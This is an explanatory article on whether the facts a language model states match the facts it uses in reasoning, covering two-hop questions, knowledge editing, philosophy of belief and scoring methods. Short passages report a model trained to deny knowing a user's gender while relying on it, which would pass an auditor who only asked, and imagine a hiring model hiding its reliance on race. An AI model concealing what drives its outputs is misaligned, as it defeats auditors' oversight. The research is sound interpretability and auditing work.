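# Consistency between the facts a language model states and the facts it uses in reasoning

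## What it means to state a fact and to use it

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a factual question correctly and then give another answer that is inconsistent with the first. Researchers who study this compare what a model says when asked for a fact directly with what its other answers and actions depend on. The comparison helps show how well a model's answers to direct questions predict what it will do.

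A language model might correctly tell a user that the inventor Nikola Tesla died at age 86, and then that the element with atomic number 86 is radon. If the user next asks for a one-word answer to which element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, the model might still wrongly answer "francium".

Francium is element 87. Tesla was born on 10 July 1856 and died on 7 January 1943, aged 86, but subtracting the years without accounting for his birthday gives 87. The model may therefore have used 87 in its reasoning while stating 86 when asked for his age. If it had answered "gold", which is element 79, a guess would be more likely, because no obvious mistake about Tesla's age gives 79. A single answer isn't enough to determine whether the model used the wrong age or guessed.

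A *stated fact* is a model's answer to a direct question about that fact. A *used fact* is the version of a fact that the model's answer to another question, or its action, depends on, in the sense that a different fact would have led to a different answer or action. For example, a model may correctly answer "radon" when asked which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, 86. If the user adds "suppose Tesla had died at 79", a model that uses the age should switch to "gold". A model that still answers "radon" reached that answer some other way, perhaps through a memorised association, so its earlier right answer was no evidence that it had used the age.

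### How a language model comes to an answer

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Big models have many billions of them. The network takes the user's text, called the prompt, and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A model might give Tesla's age as 86 nine times in ten and as 87 the tenth time. "The model states 86" therefore means that the model tends to answer 86, and a tester has to ask more than once to find that tendency.

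Training sets a model's weights. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and developers adjust the weights to reduce its errors. The resulting model is good at continuing documents, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes in its developer documentation that such models are not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Developers therefore finetune the model, training it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of material, such as examples of helpful replies. Finetuning can change what a model says about a fact without changing how it uses the fact, and the reverse also happens.

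*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) describes models as holding a large volume of factual knowledge in their parameters, or weights. The weights make "86" a probable continuation of "Tesla died at the age of", but they don't contain a table with a row for Tesla. Asking which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death sends a different text through the same weights, and nothing guarantees that the calculation produces 86 as a step toward the answer. Someone with a notebook would look at the same line for both questions, but it takes a test to find out whether a model's two answers rely on the same information.

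Whether a model uses a fact can depend heavily on whether it may write before it answers. The reasoning it writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. If the model first writes that Tesla died at 86, the number is in the text, and it only has to recall which element has atomic number 86. If it must answer at once, it has to combine the facts internally, which researchers call latent reasoning. The model that answered francium might well have reached radon with two lines of working. A tester who reports that a model "fails to use" a fact should say whether the model could write out its reasoning first.

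The Tesla question is a two-hop question: answering it requires combining two facts, the first of which identifies the subject of the second. The item that links them, here the number 86, is the bridge entity, and the question never names it. Researchers often write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, which makes the structure easy to see:

- (Tesla, age at death, **86**)
- (**86**, element with this atomic number, radon)

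The question supplies "Tesla" and the two relations. The model has to supply 86 for itself and then radon.

Two-hop questions became a standard test because they require about the smallest inference possible. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, point out that if models could not answer them without a chain of thought, many complex tasks would also require models to write out their reasoning, where people could read it. Earlier studies had found that models struggled, though Balesni and colleagues judged the evidence on the gap between latent and written reasoning mixed. The strongest models of 2026 answer many two-hop questions without a chain of thought, and some questions with four or more links.

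Smaller models still fail at very simple versions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens, then gave them seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question. Guessing would score 33.3%. Only the largest standard transformers scored higher, at about 50%, and even they didn't do so reliably. Most of that lead disappeared when 500 tokens of other text surrounded the sentences. The prompt contained all the facts, so missing knowledge can't explain the failures.

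### The four possible cases

A model may or may not state a given fact and may or may not use it, which gives four combinations. The examples below are ones a chatbot user might see.

| Case | Answer to the direct question | What the model does later |
|---|---|---|
| Stated and used | The museum closes on Mondays. | For a trip on Monday and Tuesday, it puts the museum on Tuesday. |
| Stated but not used | Marzipan contains almonds. | For a guest with an almond allergy, it suggests a marzipan cake. |
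| Used but not stated | It has no information about where the user lives. | It quotes prices in pounds and gives 999 as the emergency number. |
| Neither | It cannot say when the village library opens. | It plans an errand to the library without regard to opening times. |

A single observation rarely shows for certain which of these rows a model belongs in. A model that picked the day at random would get the museum plan right half the time. The model might have used pounds and 999 because of the user's British spelling, in which case it relied on a guess about the country that it did not mention when the user asked. Testers need the library row because a model that fails to state a component fact and then misses the two-hop question has shown only ignorance, so they have to ask the component questions first.

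If the explanation by subtraction is right, the francium model belongs in two rows, because it states the age 86 without using it and uses the age 87 without stating it. The definition of a used fact refers to a *version* of a fact because a model that does not use the version it states may be using a different one.

### Why the difference matters in practice

Most factual tests question the model directly, which is the easiest way to find out what it will rely on, but they can overstate what it will act on. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, in a maze where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model received the whole map as text at every step. The researchers also asked it separately, about the same positions, whether it held the key and whether a wall lay in a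 given direction. The paper gives three examples in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the direction it had chosen, but moved into the wall anyway.

Three selected cases are weak evidence of how often this happens, but the same study includes a more informative count. While the model reasoned about a move, its leaning changed 161 times from a best available move to a worse one, and in 66 of those changes all six of its reports about the current state stayed correct. However, Okcu and colleagues obtained the reports in separate runs, and a question about a wall draws the model's attention to the wall. The reports therefore show that the model could state the fact when asked, but not whether anything about the wall affected its choice of move.

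The second practical problem is correcting a fact that has gone out of date without training the whole model again. Knowledge editing does this, usually by altering some of the weights. Cohen and colleagues argued that asking the edited model for the new fact, the obvious check, is too weak a test. If an edit makes a model answer that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also answer that Jack is the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. The editing methods of 2023 often changed the first answer without changing the answers that follow from it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) extended the check to practical work. The researchers implanted the false claim that cakes bake at 450 °F, rather than the usual 350 °F, and asked for things like the control code for a smart oven. A model that has only learned to repeat the claim will give 450 in conversation but may still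 write 350 into the code. Across 24 implanted claims, a leading method of directly editing weights carried over poorly to such tasks, while training on many documents written as if the claim were true did much better.

The most worrying practical case is a model that relies on something it denies knowing. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) deliberately built such a model in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They finetuned it on first-person questions about health or daily life, with replies that always fitted a user of one gender, and also trained it to deny knowing the user's gender. Afterwards it said it had no information about the user's gender, so an auditor who only asked would have cleared it. Yet on questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender, it did about as well as an ordinary model that had the gender in its prompt.

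### Why a mismatch is not in itself a lie

A gap between the facts a language model states and the facts it uses can have many ordinary explanations, and a tester has to check these before considering dishonesty. Readers may suspect dishonesty first because a person who says one thing and acts on another often has something to hide.

Some gaps between the facts a model states and the facts it uses come from the measurement. Sampling can produce a stray answer. Wording can also change the answer, and *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys studies in which logically equivalent prompts led to different results. In other cases the marking is at fault. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined questions that a model answered correctly before finetuning but was marked wrong on afterwards. Most of the wrong marks came from mismatches of format or length, not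 from lost facts, and only a minority of the answers clearly named the wrong thing.

A real failure to produce a fact can be just as innocent, because a model may have learned the fact but be unable to retrieve it through a particular form of request. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) found that identical training on the same new facts led to different retrieval later, depending on which forms of request had appeared in the model's earlier training. A model may therefore produce a fact in response to one sort of question but not another, and either question might be the "direct" one.

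A model may also retrieve both facts but fail to combine them. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network from scratch on invented facts so that they could control everything it had seen. The network learned the single facts but failed two-hop questions whose second fact had appeared in training only on its own, never as the second step of a combination. An eight-layer network trained on symbols differs greatly from a commercial chatbot, but it produces the same pattern of correct single facts and wrong combined answers, without any motive to conceal what it has learned.

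When a model has to act on facts, its errors can have further causes. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tested models on tasks in a simulated household and found that the gap between knowing and doing was the largest source of error for every strong system. Depending on the system and the situation, the model failed to combine facts, was distracted by irrelevant cues, or chose the wrong next sub-goal. One fast model read the state of the household almost perfectly, but telling it the next sub-goal raised its score by 16 points. No amount of extra facts had the same effect, so attributing its errors to unused facts would have led to the wrong fix.

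Role-play also produces a mismatch. A model playing a flat-earther will state that the earth is flat, but when a user later asks for a flight route, it may plan one for a round earth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses similar follow-up questions, whose answers should differ depending on whether the model believes its earlier claim or is only stating it.

A model can also use a fact without being able to state it, and this doesn't require secrecy either. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), finetuning taught models to leave certain ingredients out of recipes. Compliance rose from 4% to 90%, while the score for reporting the constraints on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The training rewarded the behaviour but did nothing to improve the models' ability to describe it. The parallel is loose, because a habit of avoiding an ingredient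 is not quite a fact. Slocum and colleagues report a closer case, in which a model implanted with the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that made the same claim.

A speaker who lies believes one thing and asserts another in order to mislead. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, observe that deception is relative to belief, so an evaluator has to establish what a model believes before calling any answer deceptive. They also point out that people contradict themselves in the same ways. Someone may put an event at 60% and still turn down a bet on it at favourable odds, and nobody concludes that the 60% was a lie. In their experiments, such inconsistencies were much less common in the most capable models. Whether a model's use of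 a fact can count as evidence of belief is a separate philosophical question. Even the model that denied knowing the user's gender, the example here that looks most like lying, did so because its developers had trained it to.

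## Why using a fact counts as evidence of believing it

People usually learn what someone believes by asking, but they also watch what the person does. A man who says the ice on a pond is safe but then walks around the pond probably doubts it. Philosophers have tried to explain why actions are such strong evidence of belief, and most of their reasons also apply to a language model that states one fact but uses another in its reasoning.

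### Beliefs as maps

In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey proposed that how strongly a person believes something is, roughly, how far they are prepared to act on it. He rejected measuring belief by the strength of a feeling of conviction, because people have almost no feeling about the things they are surest of.

Most beliefs lead to no action most of the time. Ramsey seldom thought about his belief that the earth is round, but it would have guided him whenever it was relevant. He compared belief to arsenic, which is poisonous even if nobody ever swallows it, because it would kill anyone who did. The definition of a used fact also depends on what would happen under certain conditions.

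The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* quotes a 1929 manuscript in which Ramsey called a belief a "map by which we steer". On this view, a person can state one belief and act on another, and a believer doesn't need to speak at all. A chicken that has learned from unpleasant experience to avoid a certain kind of caterpillar believes, in Ramsey's sense, that those caterpillars are poisonous.

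But a lot of the information in people's heads guides their behaviour without being something they believe. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) describes an experiment in which men saw two nearly identical photographs of the same girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but couldn't say why. Some state in them had registered the size of her pupils and influenced their judgement, but Stich thought it odd to call that state a belief. He called such states subdoxastic, meaning "below belief".

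Stich named two features of beliefs that the information about the pupils lacks. People can normally report what they believe, and their beliefs are inferentially integrated, which means that a belief can combine with almost any other to produce new ones. Someone who believes that the museum closes on Mondays, and remembers that today is Monday, can conclude that the museum café is closed too and that a friend who works there is probably at home. The information about the pupils influenced one judgement but led to no further conclusions.

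Inferential integration suggests that a tester should check whether a model can use a fact in several kinds of inference. A model that can name radon as the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, but can do nothing else with that age, may have only a narrow association. The evidence that it believes the fact is stronger if it can also add 14 to the age and say whether the age is even.

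Stich's point about reporting is a reason to keep asking the model directly as well. He allowed an exception for beliefs that some mechanism actively stops a person from reporting, such as the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis. The model that Cywiński and colleagues trained to hide the user's gender arguably fits this exception, because separate training taught it to deny knowing the gender. The models that learned to leave certain ingredients out of recipes but cannot say that they do seem more like the men with the photographs.

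Someone can also judge a claim to be true without using it in reasoning. A post on the philosophy blog Brains, also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who judges that a certain principle of grammar is true, and believes that if it is true then the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken, but has no tendency to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Similarly, a model might state that marzipan contains almonds and then offer it to a guest with an almond allergy.

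People can sincerely state a belief and fail to act on it, even when the subject matters a great deal to them. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2010) describes Juliet, who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that the races are equally intelligent. Yet when she sits on a hiring committee, the black applicants never seem to her the most capable. Schwitzgebel calls this an "in-between" case of believing, in which it is not quite right to say either that she has the belief or that she lacks it.

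Some philosophers, known as intellectualists, would say that Juliet believes whatever her considered judgement is. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* argues against this view, on the grounds that a useful notion of belief should direct attention to what we ought to care about most, which is how people act and react overall. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* disputes the assumption that spoken judgements are more sophisticated than other behaviour, and concludes that the states behind both are equally good candidates for belief. If that is right, neither a model's direct answers nor its other behaviour should automatically count as better evidence of what it believes.

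The *use criterion* applies these ideas to language models by counting a state as a belief only if it guides the model's inferences and outputs as a belief would. A correct answer to a direct question is one such output, but it is weak evidence by itself because a model can state a fact without using it in other inferences or outputs.

### Information available for some purposes only

Knowing that Juliet is an in-between case doesn't help a colleague much in predicting what she will do next. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, offer a more informative description. They compare two telephone books with the same listings, one sorted by name and the other by number. Only the second lets a reader quickly find out whose number is 545-3899. Memory can work the same way. Their character Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows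 Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't recall her name.

If we say that Jack believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say that he doesn't, we predict that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo therefore replace the yes-or-no answer with an access table, which lists the situations a person may be in and the information immediately available to them in each. They call a mind fragmented if its table needs more than one row.

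A table for the model that answered "francium" might look like this, if the explanation by subtraction is right:

| Situation | Information available |
|---|---|
| Asked how old Tesla was when he died | Tesla died at 86 |
| Asked for a one-word answer that depends on his age at death | Tesla died at 87 |
| Asked the same question with room to write out its reasoning | Tesla died at 86 |

The table is more specific than "the model is confused about Tesla's age", which would be just as true if the first two rows were swapped. We can also use it to predict the model's answers. If the middle row is right, the model should answer 101 when asked for a one-word answer to Tesla's age at death plus 14. If it answers 100, the row is wrong or too broad.

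Elga and Rayo recommend rows narrow enough to capture most of what the subject does but broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description. A table with a separate row for every wording of every question would fit any behaviour without explaining it.

One rival account is that the belief itself changes from moment to moment. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, defends a version of this for people who calmly say that death is not bad and later tremble when it is close. Elga and Rayo would ask what about the person beforehand made different beliefs appear in different settings. This question is especially important for a language model, because its weights normally stay the same between questions. Whatever makes the model produce 86 in one case and 87 in the other was already there, so a description of the model has to mention both results.

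Elga and Rayo prefer to say that a model believes a fact when the whole table predicts a "sufficient portion" of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with that belief. They don't specify how much is sufficient, but they reject the rule that a model believes a fact if it appears in at least one row.

### Four standards for belief inside a network

Access tables do not specify what happens inside the subject. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) instead ask what a representation inside a language model would have to be like to count as a belief. A representation here is a pattern in the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. Researchers look for such patterns with a probe, a small separate model that takes the activations for a sentence and predicts, for example, whether the sentence is true.

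They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: what the probe reads from the network should mostly be true, on subjects where the model can be expected to know the truth.
- Coherence: the readings should be logically consistent, or nearly so, and shouldn't change when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the network should work for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
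- Use: the model should tend to use the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, to determine what it outputs.

Accuracy matters because true beliefs are meant to help explain why a model performs well. However, testers can easily mistake another property for truth, because they can only check settled facts, and on those facts truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that had scored over 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they gave the probes some training on other negated sentences, which showed that the probes had found something other than truth.

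A probe can also give coherent readings while tracking the wrong thing. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a probe detecting whether most Westerners believe a statement could pass the usual coherence checks as well as one detecting whether it is true. A probe that works on many subjects is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one of them, but the evidence they discuss on this kind of uniformity is mildly unfavourable. A 2023 study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false statements about cities differed between positively and negatively phrased statements.

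Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a practical requirement that makes a representation useful to the people studying it. The use standard is closer to Ramsey's view of belief. Information in a network could be accurate, coherent and uniform but still fail the use standard because it has no effect on what the network writes.

### Why look inside, and how to test for use

An experimenter can find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow by offering a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works on a language model, which can't receive the dollar and may not want it. In 2024 they also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. That reason has weakened, because researchers can now watch models act in mazes and simulated households. The other half of their argument, which still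 holds, is that an experimenter can read every number in a network, change any of them, and restart from exactly the same state, which nobody can do with a person.

Auditors have a practical reason to check what a model uses in its reasoning as well as what it states. A company might use a model to interview job applicants and recommend whom to hire. The model might justify its recommendations by experience and qualifications while relying on the applicants' race. Its written justifications wouldn't reveal this, so an auditor would need another way to find out what the recommendations depended on.

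In one illustration of the test, the experimenter tells a model that it is raining, that you don't want to get wet, and that you can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model chooses the umbrella. The experimenter then finds the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry", pushes it in the direction that represents falsehood, and reruns the prompt. If the model now chooses the newspaper because it offers some protection, that is evidence that the representation was guiding the choice. In a second illustration, the model helps someone save money by choosing a $50 record player over a $75 one. After the experimenter makes "75 is bigger than 50" register as false, the model recommends the $75 one "because it is cheaper".

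In these imagined examples, both altered answers make sense given the altered belief. If the model had chosen the apple or written nonsense, the interference might simply have damaged it. A good test therefore predicts the specific wrong answer in advance and checks that unrelated answers stay the same.

Marks and Tegmark ran a test of this general kind. They asked a model whether statements were true or false, and altered the activations that seemed to represent truth to see whether its answers got worse. This is useful evidence, but judging whether a statement is true is close to answering a direct question. The umbrella example is a stricter test, because the same representation has to affect a decision that isn't about whether a statement is true.

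For the Tesla question, an experimenter would look for the activations that represent 86, replace them with those for 79 and see whether the answer changes from radon to gold. A simpler test, which needs no access to the model's activations, is to ask it to suppose that Tesla died at 79. But the model might handle a supposition in the prompt differently from a fact in its weights.

Testing whether a model uses a representation is easier for grammar than for belief. After the word "People", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". If an experimenter edits the representation of "People" from plural to singular, "is" should become the more likely word. In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding set out criteria for representations of this sort. She requires that the activations carry information about the property, that the model use them in the right way for its task, and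 that they could in principle misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein compare these criteria with their own.

Harding's information requirement corresponds to Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement, and both lists include use. Herrmann and Levinstein don't need a separate rule about misrepresentation, since anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. Coherence and uniformity have no general counterpart in Harding's list. The important practical difference is in how use applies, because it is clear what a model should do with a plural noun, while what it should do with the fact that umbrellas keep people dry depends on its goal.

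### Judging belief from behaviour alone

Many philosophers would say that we can identify a system's beliefs without looking inside it. Interpretationism is the view that a system has a belief if attributing that belief, along with others and some goals, makes sense of its behaviour and helps to predict it. Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed influential versions of this view for people. An interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language begins by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and uses that to work out the rest. Statistical tests of whether a model's reported probabilities predict its decisions take a similar approach.

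In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied language models using only their inputs and outputs. They asked models whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings. They scored only the examples where a model said yes to both of the first two questions, and counted it as coherent if it also said yes to the third. Larger models tended to do somewhat better, but there was no clear trend, and the small Claude-instant-1.2 was both the most accurate and the most coherent model they tested.

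This shows that a model's stated facts can fit together, but not that the model uses them. A model may answer that blackbirds have wings only because it has read this many times, without relying on what it knows about birds. Ward and colleagues themselves call question-answering a narrow window onto belief. To find out whether the answer about wings depends on the model's other answers, a tester would have to change one of those, for example by inventing a species and calling it a bird in one version of the prompt and a fish in another.

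The two approaches can disagree. Suppose a model gave the right answers about Tesla's age in every situation, but through thousands of separate memorised associations. An interpretationist could say that it believes he died at 86, since attributing that belief to it predicts what it does. Herrmann and Levinstein would allow that such a model tracks the truth in some sense, but not that it has a single belief-like representation.

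A tester who can use a commercial model only through its chat window can observe only its behaviour. That is enough to test whether the model uses a fact, as long as the tester varies the fact and checks how the model's answers change.

### Objections to the use criterion

An action depends on what an agent wants as well as on what it believes, so the same action can fit very different beliefs. Ramsey's own example shows how large the effect can be. A traveller has chosen a road that he thinks is probably right, and sees someone across the fields who could tell him for certain. Let *r* be the value of arriving at the right place, *w* the value of arriving at the wrong one, and *p* his degree of belief that he is on the right road. Carrying on is worth *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w* on average. Walking a distance *d* to ask has a cost *f(d)*, but then he is sure to arrive, so asking is worth *r* − *f(d)*.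 If *d* is the furthest he would just be willing to walk, the two are equal, and

*p* = 1 − *f(d)* / (*r* − *w*)

Suppose the traveller values avoiding that walk at 2 units. If he values the right place 10 units more than the wrong one, his degree of belief is 0.8. If he values it only 4 units more, the same walk implies a degree of belief of 0.5. An observer who doesn't know how much more he values the right place can't tell which degree of belief he has.

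Testers can largely deal with this by keeping the goal the same and changing only the fact, which is why the umbrella prompt says that you don't want to get wet. Reversing the goal also helps. Herrmann and Levinstein note that an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, though they would behave differently. A tester could ask which desserts are safe for a guest with an almond allergy and, in a separate conversation, which desserts to keep away from that guest. A model that uses the fact that marzipan contains almonds should leave marzipan off the first list and put it on the second.

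The criterion may also seem unfair to weak reasoners. A child may believe that Tesla died at 86 and know that radon is element 86 without connecting the two. Adults miss connections too. Most people know how to spell "dreamt", but they still have to think when Elga and Rayo ask for an English word ending in "mt". Stich noted that nobody draws every possible conclusion from what they believe.

The criterion doesn't require anyone to draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, develop a theory of rational decisions for agents who don't know everything that follows from their beliefs, in which more of the obvious consequences become available as attention shifts. A tester can allow for such gaps by choosing inferences that the model can make with other facts. Suppose a model is asked which element's atomic number equals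 Tesla's age at death. If it can't answer even when the prompt gives the age, its failure isn't evidence about whether it believes that he died at 86. But if it easily answers the same question about other people and fails only with Tesla, the failure does count against the belief.

A missed inference can have more than one cause. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes two explanations. In one, called fragmentation, the thinker's information is divided between separate states. The other is based on how the thinker processes representations. This resembles the difference between a language model not retrieving a fact and retrieving it but failing to apply it.

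The broadest objection is that language models have no beliefs for their behaviour to reveal. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan's 2022 claim that a basic language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". They reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans came to track the truth in some areas because that helped them survive and reproduce. A network trained to predict text might also come to track the truth, because much of the text it has to predict is about the world.

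That reply shows only that a language model could have beliefs. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, call it plausible that language models have degrees of belief but find the evidence inconclusive. They give little weight to models' reports of their own confidence, because training makes models good at imitating human language. They also argue that finding information about truth inside a network doesn't settle whether the network has beliefs. A system's desires could in principle happen to be stronger for true statements, and a probe could then predict truth from those desires rather than from beliefs.

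This last point supports testing whether a model uses a fact. If a representation is a belief that umbrellas keep people dry, changing it should affect the choice to take an umbrella as a change in belief would, which differs from the effect of a change in desire. A sceptic can still refuse to call the representation a belief, but most of the practical questions remain. For example, a host with an allergic guest still needs to know whether the model will take almonds into account.

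### What to settle before testing

Ramsey compared the degree of a belief to the time between two events, which Einstein showed has no precise meaning until someone says how to measure it. The same is true of "the model believes that Tesla died at 86". Before running a test, a tester should decide which uses of the fact will count and how many must succeed.

A use of a fact is a good test of belief if a different fact would give a different answer. Asking whether Tesla lived longer than Thomas Edison, who died at 84, is a poor test of whether a model believes Tesla died at 86 or 87, because the answer is yes either way. Asking whether Tesla's age at death was an even number distinguishes the two, though a model that guesses will be right half the time. The uses should also vary, for the reason Stich gave, and if the model will be making decisions, they should include decisions as well as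 questions. The tester should leave out kinds of task that the model fails even with facts it clearly has.

The number of successes required depends partly on how easily a model could succeed by guessing. On ten questions with two equally likely answers, a model that guesses will get at least eight right about once in 18 attempts. The number required also depends on the model's settings. Keeling and Street point out that an operator can make a model's answers look more consistent by lowering its temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. If "86" appears in 95 answers out of 100, that result is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the temperature.

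The standard also depends on the purpose of the test. Someone comparing what two models know about inventors might accept success in most uses, but someone checking a menu planner for guests with allergies should want success in nearly all of them. Researchers who measure belief depth in implanted facts ask for still more, including that the fact survives a challenge. Testers have to set the standard before they see the results. Afterwards it is too easy to dismiss a failed use as unreasonably difficult, or to count the even-number question because the model happened to get it right.

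## Scoring what a model states against what it uses

To find out how often a model uses the facts it states, a tester has to collect both kinds of answer and match them up. For two-hop questions, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose pairs of linked facts, each with one clear answer that won't change over time.
2. Ask the model for each fact directly, in several wordings.
3. Ask the two-hop question that depends on both facts.
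4. Grade all the answers.
5. Compare the direct answers with the two-hop answer for each item, where an item is one two-hop question and its two facts.

Every question should go in a new conversation, so that the model can't take a fact from its own earlier answer.

Many facts that seem suitable have to be discarded. For *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues wrote several questions about each of 5,000 candidate facts from Wikipedia. They dropped a fact if any of its questions was ambiguous or had more than one right answer, which left 2,150.

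### Deciding whether the model states a fact

A direct question can be open ("How old was Tesla when he died?") or multiple choice. An open question is usually the better match for a two-hop question, because both require the model to produce the answer, 86, without seeing it. With multiple choice, the model only has to recognise 86 and may just guess.

A tester should ask for a fact in the direction that the two-hop question needs, because a model that can give the atomic number of radon may not be able to name element 86. Calderon and colleagues asked about each fact in both directions, for example where the band Oasis played its first show and which band played its first show there. Among facts that GPT-5 could complete in their original context, it recalled 82.9% in the direction of the source text but only 74% in reverse. When the questions were multiple choice, the reverse direction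 was no harder for any of the 13 models.

Grading can also make a model seem to have lost facts that it still has. *Knowing but Not Saying* (August 2026) measured this effect after finetuning on multiple-choice medical questions. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the share of open answers marked right fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy on the same facts hardly changed. Open answers had to match a reference answer exactly, and mismatches in format or length accounted for 77.3% of the 300 newly wrong answers that the researchers examined. With four examples in the prompt, the model got 90% of the 300 right again. At least 38 of these recovered answers had failed for some other reason, so format can't explain the whole drop.

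Testers can avoid much of this problem by showing the model what a good answer looks like and grading by meaning. Calderon and colleagues used a language model as the grader, and a second model agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 answers. One disagreement was over whether "approximately 160 million" was right when the reference answer was 159.2 million. In a consistency test, the direct answer must be precise enough to answer the two-hop question. For example, if that question asks which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, "in his eighties" is true but too vague to identify the element.

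A tester also has to choose how many times to ask each question. Calderon and colleagues drew eight answers to each one and required more than half of the gradable answers to be right. A model that gives the right age 80% of the time will pass a one-answer test 80% of the time. With eight answers, it will pass about 94% of the time if at least five must be right, and about 17% of the time if all eight must be right.

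Repetition also helps rule out guessing on multiple-choice questions. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a model guessing among five options has about a one in ten million chance of getting ten out of ten right. This assumes the guesses are independent. A model that favours option B will keep choosing B, so the tester should shuffle the options each time.

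Scoring also requires deciding how many wordings of a question the model must pass. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as known only if the model passed all four open questions about it, two in each direction. They found that rewording made no significant difference to success in any of 104 comparisons. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model could fail on different items under different wordings and still have the same total. An item-by-item comparison depends on which items pass, so the result for every wording is worth recording.

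Scoring also needs a rule for refusals and hedges. Calderon and colleagues left refusals and partly right answers out of the calculation, so a question with three right answers, one wrong, two partly right and two refusals scored 3/4. These ungradable answers were rare in their data, and other ways of counting them barely changed the results. But under this rule, a cautious model that refuses seven times and answers correctly once would score 100%. In a consistency test, it makes more sense to count a refusal as not stating the fact and to report how often the model refuses. A hedged answer such as "I think he was 86" still states the fact.

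### The compositionality gap

After grading, the tester keeps the items on which the model stated both facts correctly and counts how many of those two-hop questions it got wrong. Ofir Press and colleagues, who introduced this measure, called it the *compositionality gap*:

gap = 1 − P(use question correct, given component facts stated correctly)

P is the proportion of items. In a hypothetical example, a tester gives a model 400 items and asks for each fact in a main wording and several rewordings.

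| Direct answers | Items | Two-hop answer right | Two-hop answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts right in every wording | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Both right in the main wording, but not in every rewording | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| At least one fact wrong in the main wording | 100 | 10 | 90 |

If a correct answer in the main wording counts as stating a fact, the model states both facts on 300 items. It answers the two-hop question correctly on 180 of them, so the gap is 1 − 180/300, or 40%.

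The model answers 190 of the 400 two-hop questions correctly, an overall accuracy of 47.5%. Its errors include both questions where it doesn't know the facts and questions where it fails to use them. A second model might state both facts on only 200 items but answer 180 of those two-hop questions correctly, along with 10 of the others. Its overall accuracy would also be 47.5%, but its gap would be only 10%. A developer might want to teach the second model more facts, whereas the first more often gets questions wrong even when it states both facts.

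Also reporting accuracy on single facts doesn't solve the problem, because a model that gets 80% of the ages and 80% of the elements right could get both right on anywhere from 60% to 80% of the items, depending on how much its mistakes overlap.

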